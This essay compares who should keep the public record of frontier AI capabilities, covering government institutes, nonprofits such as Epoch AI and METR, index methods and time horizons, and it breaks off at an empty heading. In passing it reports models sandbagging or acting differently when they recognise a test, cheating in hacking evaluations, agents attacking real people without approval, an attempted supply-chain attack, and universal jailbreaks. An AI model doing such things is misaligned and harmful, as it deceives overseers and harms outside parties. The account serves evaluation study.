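# Who should maintain the authoritative public record of what frontier AI can do?

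## What a public tracker of AI capabilities does and who runs one today

A public tracker of AI capabilities is an open record of what frontier models can do. Frontier models are the few general-purpose AI models that lead the field at a given time. In December 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A tracker's host, the body that runs it, adds to the record as new models come out. Some trackers are web pages that give every model one score, while others are long reports on what models can do in biology, hacking or software engineering. The current hosts are government institutes, nonprofits, a university, an international panel of scientists, and companies that sell either AI or information about it.

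Governments use these records to judge when to act, companies use them to decide what to buy, and researchers and voters use them to check sellers' claims. Developers know their own models best. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also largely control which tests are run, who runs them, and what the public sees.

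### Regulators, auditors and forecasters do something else

A tracker's findings have no legal force. If tests show that a model can break into a well-defended network, the host publishes the result, and a regulator or court decides whether anyone must act on it. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same rule to independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that some US states have begun to recognise as checkers of AI systems. They say these organisations' findings should be "evidence, not verdicts".

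An audit examines a single company in more depth than a tracker does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for outside assessment of a leading developer's safety and security practices, most of which testing a model would not reveal. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028. A tracker compares many models from rival developers by the same standards over many years. Developers may also report privately to governments. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want officials to receive details of current and upcoming training runs, which would never appear in a public record.

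Forecasting is the easiest of these to confuse with tracking, because a good tracker produces trend lines. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Yet UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explicitly warns against reading it as a forecast. Whether the doubling continues depends on money, chips and research ideas, which tests of existing models don't measure.

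### From a new model to a published score

One case shows most of the steps. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested up to then. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been CAISSI.)

The host first needs access to the model. DeepSeek had published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so CAISI could run its own copy on cloud computers. Most leading American models are closed, so an outside tester must either buy access like any customer or get pre-deployment access, the developer's permission to test before release. A tester who wants that permission again has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, so a host's interests can influence the process even at this first step.

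Next the host chooses tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes results comparable across models. Tasks from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and then a high score may reflect memorization. A held-out test is a benchmark whose tasks developers don't get to see. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains (hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and counted two as held out. One was PortBench, its own unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

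The choice of tasks can greatly change how capable a model appears. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models released some two months earlier. On CAISI's, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results, so it couldn't pick benchmarks to suit a conclusion, but it still chose the benchmarks and the models to test. The single-model assessments that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has listed since mid-2025 all concern Chinese models. Commercial hosts make such choices too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers chip design and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate, on the reasoning that frontier models will matter most where their cost is worth paying.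 That choice is defensible, but a reader who cares about public services will learn little from the benchmark.

A score also depends on how hard the tester tries to get a model to show its full ability. This work, called elicitation, involves prompts, tools, time and computing budget. Much of it goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task in steps. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard software benchmark by almost 40 per cent over the best models with a basic scaffold. CAISI gave every model the same kind of scaffold and a fixed budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The budget was one million tokens for its hacking test and PortBench, and half a million for a public software test. This makes the comparison fair but can leave every score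 too low, and CAISI's results on the public test do tend to be lower than other evaluators'. A developer benefits from thorough elicitation on a coding benchmark it plans to advertise, and from weak elicitation on a test of dangerous skills.

Scoring is mechanical when an answer is either right or wrong, but other tasks require judgement. UK AISI, for example, has AI models grade the laboratory instructions that models write, using a ten-point scale on which a score below five means an essential component is missing. The institute had some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory to check that the scale was meaningful. Many hosts then use a statistical procedure to combine each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number, called a capability index.

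The organization running a tracker then has to decide what to publish. For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its public report leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is a sound reason to withhold details, but outsiders can't easily tell it from a bad one, such as a minister's embarrassment or a developer's complaint.

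A public tracker has to keep testing new models, and Kalkar and colleagues put the gap between releases at leading labs at about two months. It also has to replace its tests, because Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that a benchmark lasts one to three years before the best models score too high for it to tell them apart. The host therefore has to keep paying for new tasks, which the publisher of a single report does not.

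### How many benchmarks become one number

Averaging won't do, because models rarely take the same set of tests, and 50 per cent on a hard test means more than 50 per cent on an easy one. The usual remedy is item response theory, which comes from psychological and educational testing, where examiners face the same problem with students and exam questions. In its simplest form each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

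P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance is 73 per cent when its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 27 per cent when it is one unit lower.

An imaginary example has three models and two benchmarks, and the tasks within each benchmark are equally difficult. Only differences matter in the formula, so the zero point is a choice, and here it is the difficulty of the easy benchmark.

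| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | not tested | 50% | 2 |

A solves half of the easy tasks, so its ability equals their difficulty, which is 0. B solves 73 per cent of them, so its ability is 1. B also solves 27 per cent of the hard tasks, so their difficulty is 2, one unit above B's ability. C solves half of the hard tasks, so its ability is also 2. A and C have the same raw score on different tests, but C's odds of solving any given task are about seven times A's, and the formula predicts that C would solve 88 per cent of the easy tasks.

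The comparison depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it on the hard benchmark and B had scored 50 per cent there, the hard tasks would seem to have difficulty 1, and C's estimated ability would also drop to 1, although C had not changed. Real indexes have many overlapping models, which reduces this kind of error but does not remove it.

CAISI fitted the one-parameter formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then scaled the scores so that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, as NIST (2026) explains in a later assessment. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly fourteen times the odds. CAISI chose to weight its five domains equally. A host that cared mainly about hacking could double that domain's weight and get a different ranking from the same data.

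The best-known public index of this type is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the nonprofit Epoch AI. It uses a similar method but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and gives more weight to more informative benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch refits the index as new data arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it.

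A single overall score hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. The problem gets worse when humans are scored on the same scale as models. Most humans do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking fits both patterns, so *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability score with four.

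### The 2021 proposal and what came of it

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) made a full case for giving governments this job before any of today's institutes existed. Jess Whittlestone, then at a Cambridge University research centre, and Jack Clark of Anthropic noted that states used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally consulting experts. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to track changes.

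They wanted government to lead and to keep control of the core data, with universities and companies doing some of the work under contract. They expected this to produce results that fit the decisions officials face, bring people who understand the technology into the civil service, and make the state less dependent on outsiders. They also worried that indexes run by think tanks and companies might not last. Their model was NIST's 2019 test of more than a hundred face recognition systems, which found large differences in performance between demographic groups. Under their plan, governments would test systems already on the market, with no more access than an ordinary customer has.

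Whittlestone and Clark expected that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of oversight, lawmakers would be surprised and legislate in a hurry, and private funding would go to measurement that served commercial interests.

The UK government set up UK AISI in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart that became CAISI in June 2025. An association of such institutes began in November 2024, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the European Commission has promised money for its own evaluation capacity by 2027 and that Canada plans to expand its institute. There is also a scientific panel, the International AI Safety Report, whose *Second Key Update* (2025)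 had advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD and endorses no policy.

Whittlestone and Clark had in mind a broad statistical service covering bias, research output, robotics and the spread of AI through the economy. The institutes instead concentrate on dangerous abilities, above all in hacking, chemistry and biology, and UK AISI tests some models before release, which gives it much more access than an ordinary customer has. The prediction about private money was partly right. Outsiders run the indexes that cover the most models, but some are nonprofits, and their ties to industry vary. For example, Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind Epoch AI's index, though Epoch owns the index outright. The field is small enough that Clark was both a co-founder of Anthropic and co-chair of Stanford University's AI Index when he returned to the subject in *Information Markets and AI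 Development* (2023).

### The trackers of December 2026

| Tracker | Host | Who pays | What it measures | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Trends Report and single-model results | UK AISI | UK government | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, effects on society | First report December 2025; single results in between |
| Assessments of single models | CAISI | US government | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics; sometimes safeguards | Irregular, some within a month of a model's release |
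| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI (nonprofit) | Donors and commissioned work | General ability, from about 40 benchmarks | As results for new models arrive |
| Time horizons | METR (nonprofit) | Mainly donors | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | As METR tests new models |
| AI Index | Stanford University | University and sponsors | Technical performance, research, investment, policy | Yearly |
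| International AI Safety Report | Panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | UK government supports the secretariat | Published evidence on abilities, risks and safeguards | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis (company) | Customers | Combined benchmark score, beside price and speed | As new models appear |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis (company) | Subscribers | 206 tasks in 11 professional domains | Began November 2026 |
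| System cards | Each developer | The developer | Abilities, risks and safeguards of its own model | With each major release |

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, are trackers only in a loose sense, since each covers one company's product. The table includes them because other trackers draw on them. Epoch, for example, took its scores on older benchmarks from developers' reports, and it runs its own tests partly to offset any cherry-picking.

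### What would make one of them authoritative

"Authoritative" has at least three meanings, and a record can fit one without fitting the others. A record can be official, in that a state stands behind it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what AI can do, and part of that claim is that a government did the testing. A record can also be authoritative because it is the most accurate one available, which is closer to the sense in which Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* applies the word to Epoch's own research. Or it can be the record that most people accept, including people who dislike what it shows. A country's inflation rate is usually authoritative in all three senses, but no record of AI capabilities is yet. A ministry can make a record official in a day, whereas acceptance takes years and depends on the reader. An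 official in Beijing has little reason to trust an American agency's claim that Chinese models trail by eight months, however good the statistics.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluation needs judgement free of undue influence, the capacity to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going. Undue influence can come from the state or from the companies under test, and it helps to assess the two separately, which makes four tests for a host. An independent host can also be wrong, so the fifth test is for error.

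The first is access, meaning whether the host can get at the models that matter, with enough time and computing power, and whether it needs to see them before release. Taking part in someone else's tests isn't enough. In a 2025 international exercise, Adan and colleagues note, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but the records show no sign that it ran a model.

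The next consideration is whether the host can publish, under political pressure, a finding that its own government would rather not see. The host also needs distance from the developers in its income, staff and hopes of future access. Kalkar and colleagues don't object to companies paying for evaluation, as long as the companies don't choose the evaluator or influence the result.

Lasting funding matters because a trend line with a three-year gap is not much use. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the job. Adan and colleagues view grants somewhat more favorably than free computing credits, because an evaluator controls a grant until it runs out, while a provider can withdraw credits.

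Accuracy is the hardest of the five to check, because there is no definitive record of what a model can do. A tracker's results can be compared with other hosts' results or with how models perform on practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

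## The case for a government institute

UK AISI is the closest thing yet to the public monitor that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, so its first three years are some evidence of how well a government can do the job. Supporters of a government host cite its public mandate, its security-cleared staff, its ability to run dangerous tests, its standing to ask developers for unreleased models, and its direct contact with the people who must act on the results.

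### What a state can offer

In a democracy, it is the government's job to decide which risks from AI the country will accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A government that gets all its facts from developers can't make them well. When UK AISI's Trends Report came out, a minister described the institute, in remarks published by Computer Weekly, as "scientific capability inside government to understand these systems as they evolve". A public mandate also leads an institute to measure things that no buyer of AI models would pay to have measured. UK AISI surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

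Judging how dangerous a model is can require secret information, such as which weaknesses hostile states already exploit. UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's factsheet on the report. Its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. However, staff with security clearance also see some information that they can never publish.

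Some tests need facilities and permissions that few private groups have. In one UK AISI study, people without expert training wrote laboratory instructions for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also tests hacking by letting models attack cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that imitate a target. A rich university or company could run either kind of test, but a state has an obvious reason to run experiments that look like preparation for an attack, and established rules for keeping the dangerous details secret.

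Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. They give UK AISI early access to some models, sometimes with different safeguards from the public version, and in return its experts test their defences by attacking them. In every system it tested, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, as Transformer points out. CAISI is also a government body but has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so official status alone doesn't explain the difference.

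A government institute's direct line to government is the advantage other hosts would find hardest to copy. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published it the next day and quoted it to a committee of MPs. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact in 2027. Personal ties also help. Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, is now its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

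This closeness has a drawback. The letter is a judgement about the future, which UK AISI declined to give in the Trends Report, and a reader who thinks the letter alarmist may start to doubt the measurements too. A place inside government also doesn't guarantee influence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results had affected the decision.

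### The Trends Report of December 2025

The Frontier AI Trends Report was UK AISI's first public summary of results that had gone mainly to officials and developers. It drew on tests of more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The factsheet names five areas: cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. Unless it noted otherwise, UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at each task and averaged the results. These are some of the main numbers:

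| Area | What UK AISI measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software | Success on tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Self-replication | Success on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
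| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above (2025) |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The percentages in the biology row show how models scored relative to experts. On a related set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44 per cent and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher, or about 83 per cent. The hacking levels are loosely defined. An apprentice has one to three years' professional experience in the glossary but less than one year in the summary. In 2025 a model completed some expert-level tasks, which usually require ten or more years' experience, for the first time.

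Not every measure rose steadily. UK AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one cyber range. Models increasingly completed the easiest of these but mostly failed the other two. Safeguards varied widely between companies, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Larger models changed people's political views more in conversation, but the techniques that made models persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a separate trial, chatbots and ordinary web searches improved people's political knowledge by about the same amount.

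The report names no model and no company. Most of its charts show a line for the best result up to each date, and the table compares the safeguards of two unidentified systems. UK AISI said it wanted to show trends, not rank developers. Showing trends doesn't require secrecy, and the institute had already published named results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. A likelier reason, though the institute doesn't give it, is that it depends on developers' goodwill for access. Readers can't use the report to check a developer's system card or choose a product, but they can use Epoch AI's index for both.

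The numbers may also be too low. UK AISI often lacked permission to fine-tune models (train them further on its own material), and it gave them less computing power than they could use. When its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The institute also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, but in a few cases models identified the task as a test and behaved differently.

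### Separate reports in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned "regular editions" of the Trends Report, but its publications list up to late October 2026 does not include a second. It has dozens of separate posts instead, several of which name the models they cover: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

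The posts soon made parts of the report out of date. In December 2025 UK AISI wrote that models struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. By early May 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. Later that month the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than its December estimate of every eight months. A yearly report alone would have left the old estimate in place until the end of 2026. But the posts don't form a single record. Many cover hacking or models that misbehave, and none updates the report's charts on biology and chemistry.

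Two of the institute's 2026 findings affect how far to trust its scores. It found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can make a model look more skilled than it is. It also found that raising the limit on computing power changed the models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Testing its methods this openly makes the institute a more believable host for the record, but the findings make its scores harder to interpret.

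The institute has also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without anyone's approval during a routine hacking test. In October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. The disclosure counts in favour of a government host because it must have been unwelcome to ministers, although a failure with outside victims would have been hard to hide. The failure also weakens the argument that dangerous tests are safest when a government runs them.

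### An institute without legal powers

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, which is a division of a ministry and not a separate public body, and it is not a regulator. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a developer disagree about safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) add in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the institute power to demand a model.

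In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House relented after 17 days, a long gap when leading labs release a model roughly every two months. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that UK AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

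Several groups want a law to fix this. In 2025 the campaign group ControlAI proposed making UK AISI an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards, and said the government had already promised to turn it from an advisory into a statutory body. In January 2026 a speaker in a House of Lords debate complained, in a passage carried by Westminster Brief, that the promised rules for the most powerful models had stalled. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights preferred a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, September 2026). The business committee's November report lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as the second of ten gaps in the UK's framework.

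The government has not committed itself. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair in September that the government was still considering the "full range of potential interventions". In October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, but Muncaster's account of them includes no right to test models.

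Such a right would have limited effect because, as the MPs acknowledge, American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might respond by releasing it there later, and the White House might object again. Making UK AISI a regulator would also make it riskier for developers to show it their models, since a bad result could lead to a ban. A right of access without a power to ban would avoid that problem. A statute could also protect the institute from its own ministers, for example with a legal duty to publish, but none of the committee's ten gaps concerns the institute's freedom to publish.

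### The international network

A national institute will always look partisan to somebody abroad, and a record kept jointly by several governments might look less so. The institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could in principle keep one. So far its joint work has been about how to test AI. In July 2025 members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement and open questions about evaluation, and it continued that work in Seoul in July. It has also produced a document on best practice.

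This is useful groundwork, because without agreed methods nobody can tell a real difference between models from an accidental one. Shared software helps too, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing toolkit, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But the network publishes no running record of what named models can do. The British and American institutes have come closer to that. They jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release in 2024, and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. China does not belong to the network, so it would be hard to get Beijing to accept even a joint record.

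### The American argument for publishing

In the United States the dispute is partly about whether CAISI should publish its findings. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the centre to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks and, where appropriate, to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

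Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office to object that CAISI had stopped publishing research on frontier models. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd explains that he believes open findings help everyone who builds models or benchmarks. CAISI's public comparisons had also shown how Chinese models performed against American ones, and its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

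Budd was also responding to a shift towards secrecy. An executive order of 2 June had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking skills. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. Budd didn't oppose this and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI publishing "to the extent possible", which gives officials wide discretion. His only specific examples of useful publications concern Chinese models, so his argument supports a public record of rivals' abilities more strongly than one of American models' dangerous abilities. The joint assessment published a few weeks later also covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

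Others want to write CAISI into law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give a legal basis to CAISI's existing work, which includes managing voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Supporters hope this would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and easier for good researchers to join. According to Transformer, however, the bill would mostly let CAISI continue as it was, with more stability and a little more money. At the time, CAISI tested models without publishing the results, so the bill would not by itself create a public record.

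Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which they had not introduced by July 2026. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee independent verification organisations. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. Most Democrats disliked a provision that would override state AI laws, and this left the bill almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

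The smaller bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth may conflict with testing for safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving CAISI there would probably give it better testing facilities, but the department handles so much classified work that it might publish even less of what CAISI finds.

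## The case for an independent nonprofit

When the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, the nonprofits that test AI models carried on, since no official can give them orders. That freedom is the main reason to have a nonprofit host the record. A nonprofit can also publish within days of a model's release, put its data and code online, criticise governments as well as developers, and hire without security vetting or civil-service pay scales. Epoch AI and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) show how much of this holds in practice. Epoch AI runs the Epoch Capabilities Index and several databases. METR studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, and is best known for a chart of how long a task AI can complete.

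Epoch and METR can both publish quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch's newsletter reported its score two days later. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted version of the same model, on the day of release. But METR's speed depended on the developer. METR had tested an early version in September, and METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

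Epoch and METR are also fairly open. Epoch publishes the code behind its index. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, though it keeps some tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

There is better evidence that nonprofits criticise developers than that they criticise governments. In October METR called the evidence in an Anthropic risk report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Epoch grades other people's benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it recently rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge another four. METR's dealings with governments look more like advice. METR's *Updates* lists comments on draft American rules and written testimony to the Senate in September 2026. UK AISI and the European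 AI Office also fund METR.

As for hiring, Epoch describes its team as global, which a national agency with vetting rules would find hard to match.

### Epoch AI's index and databases

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models because they thought the field relied too much on hype. Its index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch uses item response theory to put results from its own tests, developers' reports, and independent leaderboards on one scale. It scores only models with at least four results, and it leaves out leaderboards that rate models by head-to-head comparison because the method needs scores between 0 and 1.

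Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its index. For each benchmark, it publishes a curve showing the percentage a model should score at each index value. If the curve is steep, models go from failing the benchmark to nearly perfect scores within a few index points, and the benchmark soon can't be used to tell the best models apart.

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that pace. Fable scored 24 points above GPT-5, a wider gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 17 November, Epoch rated OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable.

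Differences of a point or two deserve less attention than they get, because old scores move when Epoch refits the index. By late October, Claude Fable 5.1 had risen from the 164 that Lee gave to 166, and GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. Epoch also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail closed ones. A specialised model can also score low despite being excellent at its specialty.

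Epoch's databases track AI models and the computing power used to train them, as well as chips and chip sales, clusters of processors, data centres, companies and investment. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes this work as an open-source intelligence programme, based on public information. He says it is needed because a few people inside the industry hold most of the information about AI, while everyone else gets a limited and delayed view. Such data can help explain a capability record, because an index shows that models are improving, but not whether the cause is more computing power or whether a country has enough chips to build the next one. A government could order companies to hand over more exact figures, but it might then have to keep them secret.

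Sevilla says Epoch "won't outright make official policy recommendations", although staff can give their own opinions. It will analyze what a policy would do. If a law applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, for example, Epoch might estimate how many developers it would cover and point out that the threshold has to rise over time to keep that number small. Epoch is also neutral on whether advancing AI is good for society, a question on which its staff disagree. This restraint suits the host of a public record, because people who want opposite policies can use the same figures. UK AISI gave up some of that advantage with its letter to the prime minister.

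### METR's time horizon

Unlike Epoch's scale, METR's has a natural unit, because METR measures AI against human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which starts with a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check whether the result of each task is correct.

METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product), so one very slow person doesn't distort it much. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates.

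Next, METR connects a model to a scaffold and lets it attempt each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and normally count them as failures.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as the logarithm of human time rises, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If a model has a two-hour horizon and k is 1, its chance of success is 80 per cent on a half-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task. Epoch uses the same type of curve, but with a difficulty estimated from the models' own results instead of human working time.

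People often misread a model's time horizon. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents usually finish several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

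METR's first published result, in March 2025, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and finds that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

It did speed up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, added evidence from much harder tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats figures from The Information showing that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Epoch's index allows a crude check. When Epoch launched it, five points corresponded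 to about one doubling of METR's horizon. GPT-6 Astra was 19 points above GPT-5, or nearly four doublings, which implies a horizon of about 32 hours.

### Measuring the newest models

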